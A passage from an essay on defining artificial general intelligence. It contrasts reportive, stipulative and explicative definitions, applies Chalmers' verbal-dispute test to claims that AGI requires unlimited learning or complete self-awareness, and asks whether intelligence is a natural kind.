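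Aguilera Briones then uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. Definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on levels of capability, psychological tests and learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions needed evidence about how much human labour AI had replaced. Aguilera Briones scored the cases alone, so others might sort some of them differently.

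The paper predicts that better evidence about capabilities won't end the argument by itself. That is probably right while systems pass some tests and fail others. But the definitions sometimes agree. All of them exclude a pocket calculator, and nearly all would include a machine that could learn any job as quickly as a person, remember it for years and do it better. Only people like LeCun, or those who require something that behaviour can't show, would still object. So evidence about capabilities can narrow the dispute a great deal, even if it never ends it.

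### Three things a definition can do

Some definitions report how people use a word, and these can be wrong. A dictionary that defined "bachelor" as any man who lives alone would be mistaken. Legg and Hutter's collection of 71 definitions is useful evidence of how people use the word "intelligence", and hardly any of them require unlimited learning.

Other definitions stipulate a meaning, so they can be useless or misleading but not false. If a contract defines "the goods" as 400 chairs, nobody can object that goods are not always chairs. The $100 billion test was a stipulation, and so is Thomas's definition of AGI.

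A definition can also refine a word for a purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, they dropped some ordinary usage so that they could infer more about an animal's body and ancestry from its category. Chollet's definition of intelligence is an explication.

The objection that humans also have limits works differently against each kind of definition. If someone reports that "general intelligence" ordinarily means the ability to learn everything, the fact that people call humans generally intelligent is strong evidence against the report. If someone refines the term to compare minds, a definition that puts every human and every machine in the same category doesn't suit that purpose. But the objection can't refute a pure stipulation, because someone who decides to use "general intelligence" for unlimited learning can accept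 that humans don't have it.

This person must keep the same meaning throughout an argument. Suppose someone argues that no machine can have general intelligence, since none can learn everything, and concludes that machines will never be able to replace office workers. The premise uses the stipulated meaning of "general intelligence", but the conclusion depends on an ordinary one, because office workers can't learn everything either.

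### Barring the word

William James described a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The man goes around the squirrel if "go around" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, beside it and then behind it, because the squirrel always faces him. People can keep arguing about this even when they agree on every movement the man and the squirrel make.

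David Chalmers turned this kind of diagnosis into a test in *Verbal Disputes* (2011):

1. Forbid the word that may be causing the trouble, along with its synonyms.
2. Ask both sides to state their disagreement without it.
3. If they find a claim that they still disagree about, and it was part of the original argument, then the argument wasn't only about the word. If they can't find one, it probably was.

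Try this on "general intelligence requires unlimited learning". "General", "intelligence" and "AGI" all have to go, and so does "unlimited", because it has several meanings. These questions remain:

| Question | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Can a computer program learn every computable pattern from data alone? | No, by proof |
| Is there something that people could never understand, however long they had? | Deutsch says no, McGinn says yes, and neither has proved it |
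| Can a system with good notes do a year-long job as well as one whose parameters change? | Researchers can test this |

The last question came up in the Stratechery interview, when the interviewer wondered whether AGI would need a model that learns continuously. Brockman answered that whether a system stores memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it can learn from its users and adapt to them. If they dropped the word AGI, they could still disagree about how much a model can do with a scratchpad, and having the model work in an office for a year would provide evidence. But if they agreed about that too, and one of them still insisted that the system wasn't AGI without continuous learning, he couldn't state his objection without using that word.

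The requirement of complete self-awareness similarly splits into separate questions if we also avoid the word "self-awareness". One is whether a device can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about itself, and Wolpert proved that it can't. Another is whether human minds are machines, which Lucas and his critics disagree about with or without the word "intelligence". A third is how much better a system works if it can identify which of its answers are unreliable. Experiments can measure this, although few have.

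People may also disagree about whether it feels like anything to be the system. They can state this disagreement without the word "intelligence", so it isn't about what that word means. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be too basic to put in other terms, and conscious experience is a good candidate. Two people may therefore disagree about it even if they can't restate their disagreement in other terms.

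There may be almost nobody who thinks general intelligence requires complete self-awareness. Even Built In's explainer doesn't require an AGI to know everything about itself.

### Could a definition of intelligence be wrong?

All this assumes that people are free to choose what "intelligence" means. The opposing view is that intelligence is a real kind of thing whose nature science may one day discover. People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers. Someone who defined gold as any shiny yellow metal would have been mistaken even if everyone agreed, because some shiny yellow metals are not gold. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that many words for natural substances work like this.

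Marcus comes close to this view when he argues that it is a conceptual error to treat observable behaviour as decisive evidence of intelligence. He suggests that the core properties of general intelligence are flexibility, generality and reliability, and that a system can do well on benchmarks without them. If he is right, a system could pass every test on a list without being generally intelligent.

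The best evidence that there is something to discover may be *g*, the factor behind the correlations between different mental tests. But the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told Scientific American that such tests are only snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn calculus, which almost nobody could do a few centuries ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults were then.

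Abilities that usually occur together in people can also occur separately in machines. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, it got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Intelligence may turn out to be like jade, which people thought was one stone until chemists found that it was two minerals. A mechanism that explains broad ability in people, animals and machines, and whose loss damages many abilities at once, would be evidence that intelligence is a single kind of thing, but nobody has found one so far.

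If researchers found such a mechanism, they might also find that its learning has no fixed limit. They would then have discovered that general intelligence requires unlimited learning, much as chemists discovered that water contains hydrogen, and definitions that left this out would be incomplete. This is probably the most charitable reading of Deutsch.

But the real-kind view doesn't help anyone who thinks general intelligence requires the ability to learn everything. Chemists could discover that some supposed gold was pyrite, but only by comparing it with real gold. Humans are the main sample of general intelligence, so a theory on which no human has it would be like a theory of gold on which every gold ring is made of something else. It could still be true that no human has general intelligence if there is no such thing, as LeCun and Gopnik believe, but then general intelligence wouldn't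 require unlimited learning or anything else.
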